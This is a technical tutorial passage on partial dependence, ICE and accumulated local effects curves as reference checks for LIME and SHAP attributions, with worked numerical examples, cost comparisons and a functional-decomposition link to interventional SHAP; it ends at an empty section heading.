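# Partial dependence, ICE and accumulated local effects as reference curves for checking post-hoc explanations

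## Why check a local explanation against a curve?

A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model uses its inputs. An analyst computes it after training, without changing the model. Banks, hospitals and courts use models that nobody can read directly. A linear regression has one weight per input, which an analyst can inspect. A neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees has no single weight for each input, so the analyst has to work out from outside what the inputs do.

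A trained model maps several features to a prediction. For example, a lender's model might take an applicant's income, existing debt, requested loan and years in the current job, and return a predicted probability of default. We write the applicant's p features as x = (x₁, …, x_p) and the prediction as f(x). Many explanation methods are model-agnostic, meaning that they feed inputs to f and record the outputs, without needing access to its internal structure.

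*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) separates local methods from global ones. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance how predicted risk changes as debt rises across all applicants. A local explanation describes one prediction, for instance why this applicant's predicted risk is 22%. It usually consists of one number per feature, called the feature's attribution.

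Local explanations can expose faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. A local explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

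### LIME and SHAP

The method behind that finding was LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain one applicant's 22%, LIME generates many artificial applicants by perturbing the real one, obtains the model's prediction for each, gives more weight to those that lie closer to the real applicant, and fits a simple model g to the weighted predictions. The fit minimises

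Σ π_x(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the artificial applicants z, D is a distance, σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is, and Ω penalises complicated explanations, for example those with too many features. (For text and images, g works on a simplified version of the input, such as the presence or absence of each word.) With a linear g, the coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only that g match f near the applicant, and they note that a feature can matter a good deal locally and little globally, or the reverse.

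SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, do this with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. As the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, the expected prediction changes at each step. Each feature's change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. In an invented example, the model has only two features, income and debt, and the average prediction is 10%. Knowing only the applicant's income would move the expected prediction to 14%, knowing only the debt would move it to 16%, and knowing both would move it to 22%.

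| Order of revealing | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 14 − 10 = 4 | 22 − 14 = 8 |
| Debt, then income | 22 − 16 = 6 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 5 | 7 |

The two attributions add up to 12 points, exactly the gap between 22% and 10%. For p features the same average reads

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature j, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of adding up attributions satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, one of which is that the attributions sum to the prediction.

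The proof leaves open what v(S) should be. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so something has to stand in for the features outside S, and two answers are in use:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_−S) ]. The absent features take values from the data without regard to the values of the present ones.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The absent features take values from their distribution given the present ones.

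If only the applicant's income is known, the interventional version combines it with the debts of all applicants in the data, while the conditional version combines it with the debts of people who earn about the same. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version, then assumed that features are independent and replaced it with the interventional version, which is easier to compute.

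Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the shortcut, interventional SHAP, was the right definition. Their example has two binary features that always take the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is ½ above the average. Conditional SHAP gives ¼ to each feature, although the model doesn't use x₂, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Interventional SHAP gives ½ to x₁ and nothing to x₂. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on inputs unlike any in the data, while conditional SHAP requires an additional model of how the features are related. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the choice between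 them as still debated.

### Why explanations of the same prediction differ

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers couldn't be compared across methods, since LIME gives coefficients and SHAP gives shares of a total, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

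The team then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on a seven-feature criminal-justice dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite order (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with twenty features. But LIME and KernelSHAP, a model-agnostic way of estimating SHAP values, agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of responses either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

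Much of this conflict has an identifiable origin, and three definitions are needed to state it.

- An additive model is a constant plus one function per feature: f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p).
- An interaction is a case in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another: f(a, b) − f(a′, b) ≠ f(a, b′) − f(a′, b′) for some values of the two features, with all others fixed. An extra 10,000 of debt may raise predicted risk steeply at a low income and hardly at all at a high one.
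- Feature dependence is any statistical relation between features: P(X₁, X₂) ≠ P(X₁) · P(X₂). People with higher incomes tend to ask for larger loans.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement between attribution methods of the same kind to interactions in the model and dependence in the data. They illustrate both with the model f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄, where X₁ averages zero, X₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₄ tends to follow X₃. For an observation with X₁ = X₂ = 1, three methods give X₁ different values, each correct by its own definition. A method that considers X₁ alone and averages over X₂ gives it 0, because the positive and negative cases cancel. A method that measures what is lost when only X₁ is unknown gives it 3. SHAP gives it 1.5, because it splits the interaction equally between X₁ and X₂.

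X₄ takes part in no interaction, but its attribution still depends on the filling-in method. With interventional filling-in, its effect is 2·X₄. With conditional filling-in, X₄ also gets credit for the information it carries about X₃. The explanations coincide when the model has no interactions and the features are independent.

Other differences are estimation error. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random sampling, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP when each ran repeatedly on the same fixed classifier.

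Knowing the true attribution would help an analyst separate legitimate differences from errors, but usually there is none to consult. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a test of KernelSHAP and LIME on a rare exception, a transparent "glass-box" model whose overall feature importances are known exactly. The test compared each method's feature ranking with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings. KernelSHAP's τ rose from 0.724 with 25 explained cases to 0.870 with 500, while LIME's stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of cases. More computation may therefore improve one method's ranking but not another's, and without the true ranking nobody could have told which method had improved. Agreement among several methods is no substitute for a known answer, because explanations that agree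 closely can all be wrong, according to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026).

### Why curves look like a natural standard

An analyst in this position would want a standard that involves fewer choices than the attributions it is used to judge, and feature-effect curves seem to fit. The best known is the partial dependence (PD) curve. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, interpret it as showing, for each value of a feature, the average prediction the model would make if that feature took this value and the others kept the values they have in the data. To get one point of the curve for debt, the lender enters a debt of 20,000 for every applicant on file, runs the model and averages the results. The lender doesn't have to choose a neighbourhood width, fit a surrogate model or pick a rule for sharing credit among features.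 Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves show the predictions for each applicant separately instead of averaging them, and accumulated local effects (ALE) curves add up small changes in prediction among applicants whose debt is already close to the value in question.

The curves are also familiar. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) counts PD and ALE plots among the most popular techniques for interpreting models. Analysts can also read the curves for a single observation. Carrillo and colleagues suggest drawing a PD curve for every feature and looking up the effect at that observation's values. If SHAP gives an applicant's debt a large positive attribution, but the PD curve for debt lies well below its average at that applicant's level, the discrepancy needs explaining.

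The curve may itself need explaining, because PD, ICE and ALE curves are also post-hoc explanations and depend on a decision about how to treat the other features while one varies. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that nobody knows what a ground-truth explanation looks like, and this applies to curves as much as to attributions. A reference curve is a second description of the model, chosen because it is easier to understand and verify.

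### What a check may be meant to establish

An analyst may want to know whether an attribution describes the model, relations in the data, or cause and effect in the world. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these questions by defining what it means for a feature not to matter in each case. In the model, feature j does not matter if the prediction never changes with it, so that f can be written without xⱼ. In the data, it does not matter if it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. In the world, it does not matter if forcing it to a different value would not change the distribution of outcomes.

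In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their means, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional SHAP than by conditional SHAP. This was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional attribution βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) is exactly the amount by which the output falls when the feature moves to its mean. The experiment does show that interventional SHAP tracks what the model computes.

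Chen and colleagues' second experiment concerned the data, and the ranking of the methods reversed. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it spreads credit over the group. But this spreading is misleading for anyone who wants to understand the model. When the team predicted mortality from health-survey data without using body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit.

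The model and the data can differ in another way. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps SHAP fixed, varies the model, and finds that models whose predictions agree can still receive different attributions. Each set of attributions may be right about its own model, in which case neither is simply a fact about borrowers. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) criticize interpretability research for often conflating auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon it models. They add that, without further assumptions, even a method suited to learning about the phenomenon reveals only associations.

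Conclusions about cause and effect require further assumptions. In an example from Molnar and colleagues, wet ground helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, but hosing down the street will not bring rain. A model may rightly rely on wet ground, and an attribution may correctly show this. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the different notions of relevance coincide under certain conditions. The model and the data agree on which features are irrelevant if, among other things, the model reproduces the outcome exactly and no feature is redundant given the rest. Simple association and causation agree if feature values are assigned at random. Lending data satisfy neither condition, since repayment depends partly on luck and incomes are not assigned at random.

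PD, ICE and ALE curves mainly help check whether an attribution describes the model. They are built from predictions of f and differences between those predictions, so the record of who actually repaid affects them only through the training of f. Any causal effects they show are also effects on the model's output. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that PD plots show natural direct effects on that output, meaning the change in the prediction when one input changes and the others stay the same. For the lender, that is the effect of typing a higher income into the form. An actual pay rise might also lead the applicant to pay off debts or ask for a larger loan, and predicting the result would require a causal model of borrowers.

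## How are the three curves computed?

To compute any of the three curves, an analyst changes the value of one feature in observations from the data and records the model's new predictions. The analyst varies the feature across its whole range in every observation for PD and ICE curves, but moves it only a short way from its observed value for an ALE curve.

A model with two features and four rows of data is small enough to work through by hand:

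f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂

The rows (x₁, x₂) are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and the model's predictions for them are 0, 4, 7 and 17. The two features tend to rise together, which is feature dependence. The last term of the model is an interaction, so one more unit of x₁ adds 1 to the prediction when x₂ is 0, and 5 when x₂ is 2. All the curves below are for x₁.

### Partial dependence

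*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) described gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The paper also presented tools for interpreting such models, including the PD plot. The plot's definition doesn't depend on trees, and analysts now use it with any model.

The PD curve for feature j at the value v is

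PDⱼ(v) = E[ f(v, X₋ⱼ) ],

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j, and the expectation runs over the values these features take in the whole population. With n rows of data, an average replaces the expectation:

PDⱼ(v) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the other features of row i. The computation takes four steps:

1. Choose K values of the feature, which form the grid.
2. Take one grid value v and write it into every row in place of the feature's own value, leaving the other features alone.
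3. Run the model on the n altered rows and average the predictions. This average is the height of the curve at v.
4. Do the same for the other grid values and join the points.

In the example, when x₁ is set to v, the prediction for a row is v + x₂ + 2·v·x₂. The average of x₂ over the four rows is 1, so the PD curve is v + 1 + 2v = 3v + 1. Its values are 1, 4, 7 and 10 at v = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The slope of 3 depends on both the model and the data. With the same model and a population in which x₂ averaged 2, the PD curve would be 5v + 2. Two lenders using the same model could therefore get different PD curves for debt because their applicants differ.

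### ICE curves

An average can hide differences between rows. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each observation. The ICE curve of observation i is the expression inside the PD average:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾).

For each row, their algorithm sets feature j to each value that occurs in the data, holds the other features fixed, and records the model's predictions. The table below shows the results for the four-row example, with the predictions for the unaltered rows in bold.

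| Row | ICE curve | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | v | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 3v + 1 | 1 | **4** | 7 | 10 |
| (2, 1) | 3v + 1 | 1 | 4 | **7** | 10 |
| (3, 2) | 5v + 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 | **17** |
| Average (PD) | 3v + 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The average of each column is the PD curve at that column's feature value, so computing PD row by row also produces the ICE curves. The slopes of the ICE curves range from 1 to 5 because of the interaction. In an additive model, the curves would be parallel.

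Goldstein and colleagues suggest putting a dot on each curve at the row's actual value, because every other point on the curve is hypothetical. For example, the top right entry of the table is the prediction for (3, 0), and no row resembles that combination. The only row with x₁ = 3 has x₂ = 2, and the only row with x₂ = 0 has x₁ = 0. The prediction of 3 is not a problem here because we wrote the formula ourselves, but a trained model would be extrapolating, and its prediction could distort both the ICE curve and the PD average.

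ICE curves are the closest of the three to a local explanation, since each concerns a single observation. Goldstein and colleagues mention that one can take a new observation, from outside the training data, and draw an ICE curve for each of its features to see how sensitive its prediction is to each. For the loan applicant with a predicted risk of 22%, the curve for debt would show the predicted risk at every level of debt, with the applicant's income, requested loan and years in the job held fixed. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, notes that ICE curves are also called "ceteris paribus profiles" and "what-if plots".

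### Marginal plots, and why they mix effects

One way to avoid combinations like (3, 0) is to average only over observations whose value of the feature already lies close to v. The result is a marginal plot, or M plot:

Mⱼ(v) = E[ f(X) | Xⱼ = v ].

To estimate it, the analyst averages the predictions for the rows that fall in a small neighbourhood around v. (Some software uses "marginal plot" for PD plots, so the name can mislead.) If each neighbourhood in the example holds a single row, the M curve for x₁ consists of the bold entries in the table: 0, 4, 7 and 17.

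These are all predictions for real rows, so extrapolation is no longer a concern. But the curve now also contains the effect of x₂. If the model were f = x₂, which doesn't use x₁, the PD curve for x₁ would be flat at 1, and every ICE curve would be flat too. The M curve would still rise, with values 0, 1, 1 and 2, because rows with a higher x₁ also have a higher x₂.

Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, compare this blending of effects in M plots to omitted variable bias in regression, where a correlated variable in the model picks up the effect of a relevant one that was left out. They simulated 200 observations of two nearly equal features, generated the outcome as x₁ + x₂², and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The M plots for the two features were almost the same, each blending the linear effect of x₁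 with the quadratic effect of x₂.

For a linear model the size of the error has a formula. Grömping derives the M curve for f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂ with normally distributed features. Without the interaction (β₃ = 0), its slope for x₂ is

β₂ + β₁ · σ₁₂/σ₂₂,

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two features and σ₂₂ is the variance of x₂. Her simulations use β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −0.5, and at a correlation of 0.9 they have σ₁₂ = 9 and σ₂₂ = 25. These values give a slope of −0.14 where the model's own coefficient is −0.5. If β₁ were 2, the slope would be +0.22, and a reader of the plot would conclude that raising x₂ raises the prediction when it in fact lowers it.

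Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation in favour of M plots and notes that Friedman had already criticised them in 2001. An M curve does accurately describe how predictions tend to vary with the feature among real observations, which may be what a lender wants to know about its customers. But it is misleading to read the curve as the effect of changing the feature.

PD and M curves differ in the same way as interventional and conditional SHAP. When only feature j is known, interventional SHAP uses the PD value as the expected prediction, and conditional SHAP uses the M value. Conditional SHAP attributions can therefore have the same mixing of effects that makes M plots unsuitable as reference curves.

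### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu designed ALE to stay close to the data, as the M plot does, without picking up the effects of correlated features. Their idea was to average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a model with a derivative, the ALE curve is

ALEⱼ(v) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z ] dz − constant,

where z runs from the lowest value of the feature up to v. At each z, the expectation is the average slope of the prediction among observations whose feature value is z. The integral adds these slopes up.

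A decision tree has no useful slope, since its predictions change in jumps. The general definition therefore uses differences across small intervals and lets the intervals shrink towards zero. With a finite dataset the intervals stay finite, and the estimate is

ALEⱼ(v) ≈ Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zₖ₋₁, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ] − constant.

Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of interval k, nₖ is the number of rows in that interval, the inner sum runs over those rows, and the outer sum runs over all intervals up to the one that contains v. In steps:

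1. Cut the range of the feature into K intervals.
2. For each row, run the model twice, once with the feature at the lower end of the row's interval and once at the upper end, and subtract.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Starting from zero at the lowest value, add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve up or down so that it averages zero over the data.

For the example, take the intervals [0, 1] and (1, 3], which hold two rows each.

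| Interval | Row | Prediction at lower end | Prediction at upper end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | (0, 0) | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 0) = 1 | 1 |
| [0, 1] | (1, 1) | f(0, 1) = 1 | f(1, 1) = 4 | 3 |
| (1, 3] | (2, 1) | f(1, 1) = 4 | f(3, 1) = 10 | 6 |
| (1, 3] | (3, 2) | f(1, 2) = 7 | f(3, 2) = 17 | 10 |

The average change is 2 in the lower interval and 8 in the upper one. Adding them up gives uncentred ALE values of 0, 2 and 10 at x₁ = 0, 1 and 3.

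The computation moved each row only to the ends of its own interval, so it never used a prediction for (3, 0). It used some combinations absent from the data, such as (1, 2), but these are closer to real rows. Narrower intervals shorten the moves but leave fewer rows to average in each interval.

The subtraction removes the direct effect of x₂, because both predictions in a pair come from the same row and use the same x₂. For the model f = x₂, every difference is zero, so the ALE curve is flat, whereas the M curve rose. For Apley and Zhu's model x₁ + x₂², each difference equals zₖ − zₖ₋₁, so the accumulated curve is the correct straight line. Apley and Zhu liken the procedure to paired comparisons in statistics, where comparing each subject with itself blocks out nuisance factors.

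An interaction does not cancel in this way. In the four-row example, the ALE curve rises by 2 per unit of x₁ in the lower interval and by 4 per unit in the upper one, while the PD curve rises by 3 per unit throughout. The ALE curve bends because rows with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, which makes the prediction more sensitive to x₁. PD averages over all four values of x₂ at every point, so its curve is straight. Both calculations are correct, and they would agree if the model had no interaction or the features were independent. Specialists disagree on which is the better summary when neither condition holds.

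### Centring and the choice of grid

An uncentred ALE curve starts at an arbitrary zero, so only differences along the curve are meaningful. Apley and Zhu centre the curve by subtracting its average over the data, giving each row the curve's value at the upper end of its interval. In the example, two rows get 2 and two get 10, so the average is 6 and the centred values at 0, 1 and 3 are −6, −4 and 4. Linear interpolation at each row's own position would instead give row values of 0, 2, 6 and 10 and an average of 4.5, which would shift the centred curve without changing its shape.

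Each point on an uncentred PD curve is an average prediction, so the curve's level is meaningful. The curve can still be centred in more than one way. Over the four rows, the PD curve 3v + 1 averages 5.5, and subtracting this gives −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. Subtracting the model's average prediction for the four real rows, which is 7, gives −6, −3, 0 and 3. The 5.5 is the average of all sixteen ICE entries in the earlier table, including those for combinations that never occur, while the 7 is the average of the four bold entries. The two averages are equal when the features are independent or the model is additive.

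Centring matters when checking SHAP values, which measure distance from the average prediction. An analyst who compares them with a PD curve centred on its own mean may find a constant gap unrelated to the feature. Centring also varies by software. Grömping reports that the R package ALEPlot centres PD and ALE curves near zero, whereas ICEbox, by Goldstein and colleagues, leaves the PD curve at the average height of the ICE curves.

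The grid is the set of feature values at which the analyst evaluates the curve. Equally spaced values are simple, but for a skewed feature such as income, most of them may be wasted on a range with few applicants. A quantile grid puts about the same number of observations between each pair of neighbouring points. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) relays recommendations to use quantiles for both PD and ALE. For ALE, the choice affects the estimate as well as the drawing, because quantiles ensure that every interval contains rows to average. In the example, the intervals [0, 1] and (1, 3] follow this rule and each contain half the rows.

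Apley's *Package 'ALEPlot'*, the manual for the ALEPlot software, lists a default of 40 intervals, which produce 41 plotted points. The program may use fewer intervals for a feature with many repeated values, because several quantiles can fall on the same value. This could happen with a count of missed payments that is 0 for most applicants.

PD can handle categories without a natural order, such as the purpose of a loan, because the analyst can write each category into every row in turn. ALE needs an order because it uses differences between predictions at neighbouring values. Apley's program therefore first orders the categories by how similar they are on the other features, and the resulting curve depends partly on that order.

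### Two features at once

All three curves extend to pairs of features, which gives a surface. For a two-feature PD plot, the analyst sets both features to chosen values in every row and averages the predictions. The surface shows the features' joint effect, including the effect each has alone. The model in the four-row example has only two features, so its PD surface is the model itself.

A two-feature ALE plot shows only the interaction. The analyst divides the plane into K² rectangular cells and, for each row in a cell, computes a difference of differences:

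[ f(zₖ, wₘ) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ) ] − [ f(zₖ, wₘ₋₁) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ₋₁) ],

where z and w mark the cell's borders for the two features, and any other features keep the row's values. This measures how much the effect of one feature changes as the other moves across the cell. In the example, moving x₁ from 1 to 3 adds 10 to the prediction when x₂ = 2 and 6 when x₂ = 1, so the difference of differences is 4. The analyst averages these quantities within cells and accumulates them in both directions, then subtracts the single-feature effects and the mean.

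That subtraction makes the surface easy to misread. Using 1994 US census data, Apley and Zhu modelled the log-odds that a person earned more than $50,000. For 75-year-olds, the ALE surface for age and working hours falls by 0.5 as hours go from 35 to 80 a week. But when the single-feature effect of hours is added back, the prediction rises by about 0.6. The fall in the surface means only that the prediction rises less for 75-year-olds than for people in general.

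Correlated features also leave some cells empty. No 20-year-old has spent 25 years in their current job, so that cell contains no rows from which to compute a difference. ALEPlot uses the value of the nearest cell that contains data, and can cover the empty cells with black rectangles to warn the reader.

### Computing cost

A PD curve with K grid values requires K × n predictions, one for every row at every grid value. An ALE curve requires 2n, because the model runs on each row only at the two ends of its own interval. In the four-row example, PD takes 16 predictions and ALE takes 8. A finer grid does not increase the number for ALE. With K = 50, PD takes 25 times as many predictions as ALE for one feature. For two features, PD takes K² × n predictions and ALE takes 4n, so the ratio at K = 50 is 625.

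ICE curves for the whole dataset take as much computation as PD because they use the same predictions. Goldstein and colleagues' algorithm uses every observed value as a grid point, so it needs n² predictions. For the 30,162 people in the census data, that would be about 910 million, so a coarser grid or a sample of the rows is the practical choice. An ICE curve for one applicant needs only K predictions.

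Apley and Zhu timed both methods on a laptop, using the census data and a boosted model of 6,000 trees. A PD curve with 100 grid values took about 9 minutes, while an ALE curve with 500 intervals took about 9 seconds. For the two-feature plot, PD took 35 minutes and ALE took 15 seconds, although PD used a coarser grid. The PD and ALE plots looked nearly identical in this case.

For tree models, Friedman's weighted traversal reduces the computation PD needs by sending each grid value v down the tree once, without running the model on the data. At a split on the chosen feature, it follows the branch that matches v. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training observations that went each way. The result can differ from the row-by-row average when features are dependent, because the shares at a lower split reflect only the observations that reached it.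 Two programs can therefore draw different PD curves from the same tree and data. Suppose a tree splits the example data first at x₁ = 1.5 and then, on the upper side, at x₂ = 1.5. For v = 3, the traversal weights the two final branches equally because the two rows on the upper side split evenly between them. Averaging over all four rows would weight the branches ¾ and ¼.

Grömping offers a shortcut for approximating the PD curve of any model. The analyst resamples the chosen feature's values across rows, which breaks its link with the other features, and then computes an ALE curve on the altered data. The rows in each interval now have a typical mix of the other features, so the average change approximates the change in the PD curve. The method requires 2n predictions. Resampling also brings back combinations like (3, 0), whose values never occurred together.

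## When must a local explanation agree with the curve?

PD curves and interventional SHAP values are computed from the same kind of average prediction, so they must agree up to a constant if the model has no interactions. Interactions can make them differ without either being wrong, and determine the size of the difference. LIME's relation to the curves is looser and depends on its settings.

### Splitting a model into terms

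We can write any model as a constant, plus a function of each single feature, plus a function of each pair, each triple and so on:

f(x) = m₀ + Σ mⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ mⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + Σ mⱼₖₗ(xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ) + …

Many such splits give the same predictions, because we can subtract something from one term and add it to another. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, chose the split that fits PD. Under their rule, the terms that involve only the features in a set S must add up to the average prediction when those features are fixed and the others keep their values from the data. They proved that exactly one split obeys this rule. Its first terms are

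- m₀ = E[ f(X) ], the mean prediction,
- mⱼ(xⱼ) = PDⱼ(xⱼ) − m₀,
- mⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) = PDⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − PDⱼ(xⱼ) − PDₖ(xₖ) + m₀,

where PDⱼₖ is the two-feature PD surface. The PD curve for a feature is therefore the constant plus the one-feature term. This term is not simply the part of the model's formula that contains the feature alone. In the four-row example, the PD curve for x₁ had a slope of 3, of which 2 came from averaging the product 2·x₁·x₂ over the data.

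The interventional SHAP value of feature j combines the same terms with different weights:

φⱼ = mⱼ + ½ Σ mⱼₖ + ⅓ Σ mⱼₖₗ + …

Each sum runs over the interaction terms that include feature j. *PDD-SHAP* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2022) gives a short proof. If an observation's features are revealed one at a time, a single interaction term contributes nothing until all of its features are known, and then it contributes its full value. Features outside the term never change its contribution, so they get nothing. The features inside it are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which must add up to the term's full value. Each feature in a three-way term thus gets a third. The Shapley values for a sum of terms are the sums of the Shapley values for each term, which yields the formula.

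The invented loan applicant from the first section provides a check. If the expected predictions are interventional averages, the constant is 10, the income term is 14 − 10 = 4, the debt term is 16 − 10 = 6, and the interaction term is 22 − 14 − 16 + 10 = 2. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features, so income gets 5 and debt gets 7, the same values as in the table of orders.

Splitting an interaction equally between two features can also hide an effect. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a mean prediction of 5. Fixing x₁ alone raises the average prediction to 10, fixing x₂ alone lowers it to 3, and fixing both gives 12. The one-feature terms are then 5 and −2, and the interaction term is 4. The SHAP value of x₂ is −2 + ½ · 4 = 0, although the PD curve for x₂ is 2 below the mean at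 that value of x₂.

The importance of the interactions varies with the model. Gevaert and Saeys trained gradient-boosting models on five datasets and approximated their SHAP values using only one-feature and two-feature terms. On most datasets, this reproduced conventionally sampled SHAP values with an R² close to 0.9 or higher. However, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, found that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features at once. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples, did too, even though they tended to be less accurate than additive models. An analyst can't infer from a model's accuracy that its interactions are weak.

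### Models and features without interactions

In an additive model, every interaction term is zero, which leaves

φⱼ(x) = PDⱼ(xⱼ) − E[ f(X) ].

In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its PD curve at the observation's value, minus the mean prediction. In the simplest case, a linear model, the PD curve is a straight line with slope βⱼ and the SHAP value is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ). Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP recovers the functions of an additive model even when the features depend strongly on each other. ICE and ALE curves have the same shape as the PD curve in an additive model, so any of the three can serve as the reference curve.

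This can be used to test the software, because any discrepancy beyond the constant must come from an error in estimation or set-up. Bordt and von Luxburg ran such a test with KernelSHAP on an additive model of US travel data. They plotted the SHAP values for one feature over the model's own function for that feature, and the points lay almost exactly on the curve.

If a feature takes part in no interaction, its SHAP values follow its PD curve even when the rest of the model isn't additive. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved this for boosted trees with SHAP values computed by TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models. In the proof, if feature j enters the model additively, each tree either splits only on j or never splits on it. A tree that never splits on j gives it a SHAP value of zero and a flat PD curve. A tree that splits only on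 j is a function of one variable, so j's SHAP value is the tree's prediction minus a constant. Summed over all the trees, j's SHAP values equal its PD curve plus a constant.

Mayer illustrated the result on 82,017 synthetic workers' compensation claims, using SHAP dependence plots, which are scatter plots of a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values. In a model built from trees with a single split each, which can't contain interactions, the SHAP points ran parallel to the PD curve for every feature shown. A second model allowed interactions among all features except the claimant's sex and the date, and the two plots were parallel only for those two features. For the other features, claimants with the same value had different SHAP values, so the points scattered vertically.

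The explanation and the curve must use the same scale. Mayer's models predict the logarithm of the claim, and TreeSHAP explains that logarithm, so the PD curve must average logarithms too. Scale also matters for a lender's logistic model, which is additive in the log-odds of default but not in the probability. Suppose extra debt adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds. This raises a 2% risk to about 3.3% and a 22% risk to about 32%. On the probability scale, the effect of debt depends on the applicant's other features, which is an interaction. SHAP values in log-odds may therefore differ from a PD curve in probabilities even if both are correct.

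For features that do interact, the choice of TreeSHAP variant also matters. The path-dependent variant, which XGBoost and LightGBM use, relies on the same weighted traversal as Friedman's shortcut for PD curves. Liu and colleagues prove that with correlated features it may not converge to the interventional SHAP value as the data grows. It can also give different attributions for two trees that make identical predictions but split on the features in a different order. A check against PD curves averaged row by row therefore needs the interventional variant, with the same rows as background data.

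### A SHAP value as the average of two readings

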